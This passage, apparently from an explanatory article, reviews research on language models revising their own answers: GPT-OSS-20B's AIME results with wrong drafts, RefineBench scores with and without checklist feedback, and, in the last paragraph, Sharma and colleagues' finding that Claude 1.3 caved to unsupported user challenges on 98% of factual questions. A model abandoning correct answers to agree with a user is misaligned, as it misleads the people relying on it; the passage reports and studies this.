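Training GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 17.5% to 40.6% when it was given a wrong draft. This was still below the 51.9% it achieved with no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

Because earlier drafts influence later ones, it is also harder to judge how confident to be in an answer. Agreement among five independent samples is at least some evidence that the answer is right, but five successive drafts may agree because they all inherited the same mistake from the first.

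### Revision needs to know what to fix

People also ask models to revise answers to problems that have no single correct answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and a response passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could produce up to five drafts.

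When models had to find the problems themselves, revision changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. When the researchers told them which requirements they had missed, most of the larger models improved enormously:

| Model | First draft | Fifth draft, no feedback | Fifth draft, specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
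| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

The feedback came from the same checklist used to score the responses, so it told the models what the scoring required. The high scores show that the models can follow precise corrections, but don't show how well they would do with feedback from an ordinary user. In another test, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which requirements it had missed. Its pass rate reached 75.8%, so much of its difficulty came from not knowing what a good response should contain.

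When the researchers gave feedback on only half of the requirements, the models fixed those and continued to struggle with the rest. A factual error that nobody points out may therefore survive every round of revision.

A model that readily follows corrections may also follow mistaken ones. Sharma and colleagues had models answer factual questions, then challenged them without giving evidence, saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and the models sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For factual questions, feedback based on a source or calculation that the system can check is much safer than feedback based only on the user's opinion.
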